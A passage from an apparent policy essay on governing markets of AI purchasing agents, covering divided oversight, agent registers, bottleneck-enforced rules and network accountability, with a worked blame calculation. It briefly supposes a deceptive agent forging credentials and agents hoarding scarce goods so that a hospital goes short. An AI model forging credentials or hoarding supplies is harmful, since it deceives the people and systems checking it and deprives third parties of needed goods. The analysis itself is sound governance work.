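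This objection is a reason to divide the power, for instance by separating the service that verifies identities from the marketplace that sees the orders. The EU's Digital Markets Act forbids the largest platforms from using their business customers' private data to compete with those customers. Similar rules could apply to operators of agent infrastructure, and anyone they exclude could have a right of appeal. However, three organisations that must agree on a halt will act more slowly than one.

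Some deployers will also stay outside any voluntary scheme. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes a proposal for a global register of agents with compulsory insurance. But compulsory registration alone would not stop a deceptive agent from presenting forged credentials, a risk Arbel and colleagues warn about.

Outsiders can undermine some kinds of rules more than others. Suppose three of the purchasing firms agree to order no more than 20 units each, while the fourth stays outside the agreement and orders 30. Together they buy 90 units, and the hospital gets only 10 of the 20 it needs. If the supplier reserves 20 units for the hospital instead, the outsider cannot take them, because it has to buy from the same supplier as everyone else. A rule enforced at a bottleneck therefore applies even to agents that never agreed to it. Such a rule fails when agents can go around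 the bottleneck, for example by copying software or posting on another site.

The last objection is that blaming the network lets everyone in it escape accountability. Mukherjee and Chang accept that harm on platforms with thousands of agents may not be traceable to any one person's choices. A firm could use this to excuse its own careless settings as an emergent property of the market. To prevent that, duties to monitor the network should supplement deployers' own duties, and each warning should go to a named organisation that must respond by a deadline.

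Measuring the network can even make individual firms more responsible, because it gives them information they could not get alone. Suppose a marketplace reports that half of all purchasing agents raise their orders after a scarcity alert. A firm that had put the chance of another agent doing so at 5% could no longer honestly keep that estimate. Under Chockler and Halpern's measure, the firm's degree of blame for raising its own order would rise from less than 0.01 to about 0.44. But the marketplace would have to be careful how it shared the report, because purchasing agents that could also read it might decide to order even sooner.
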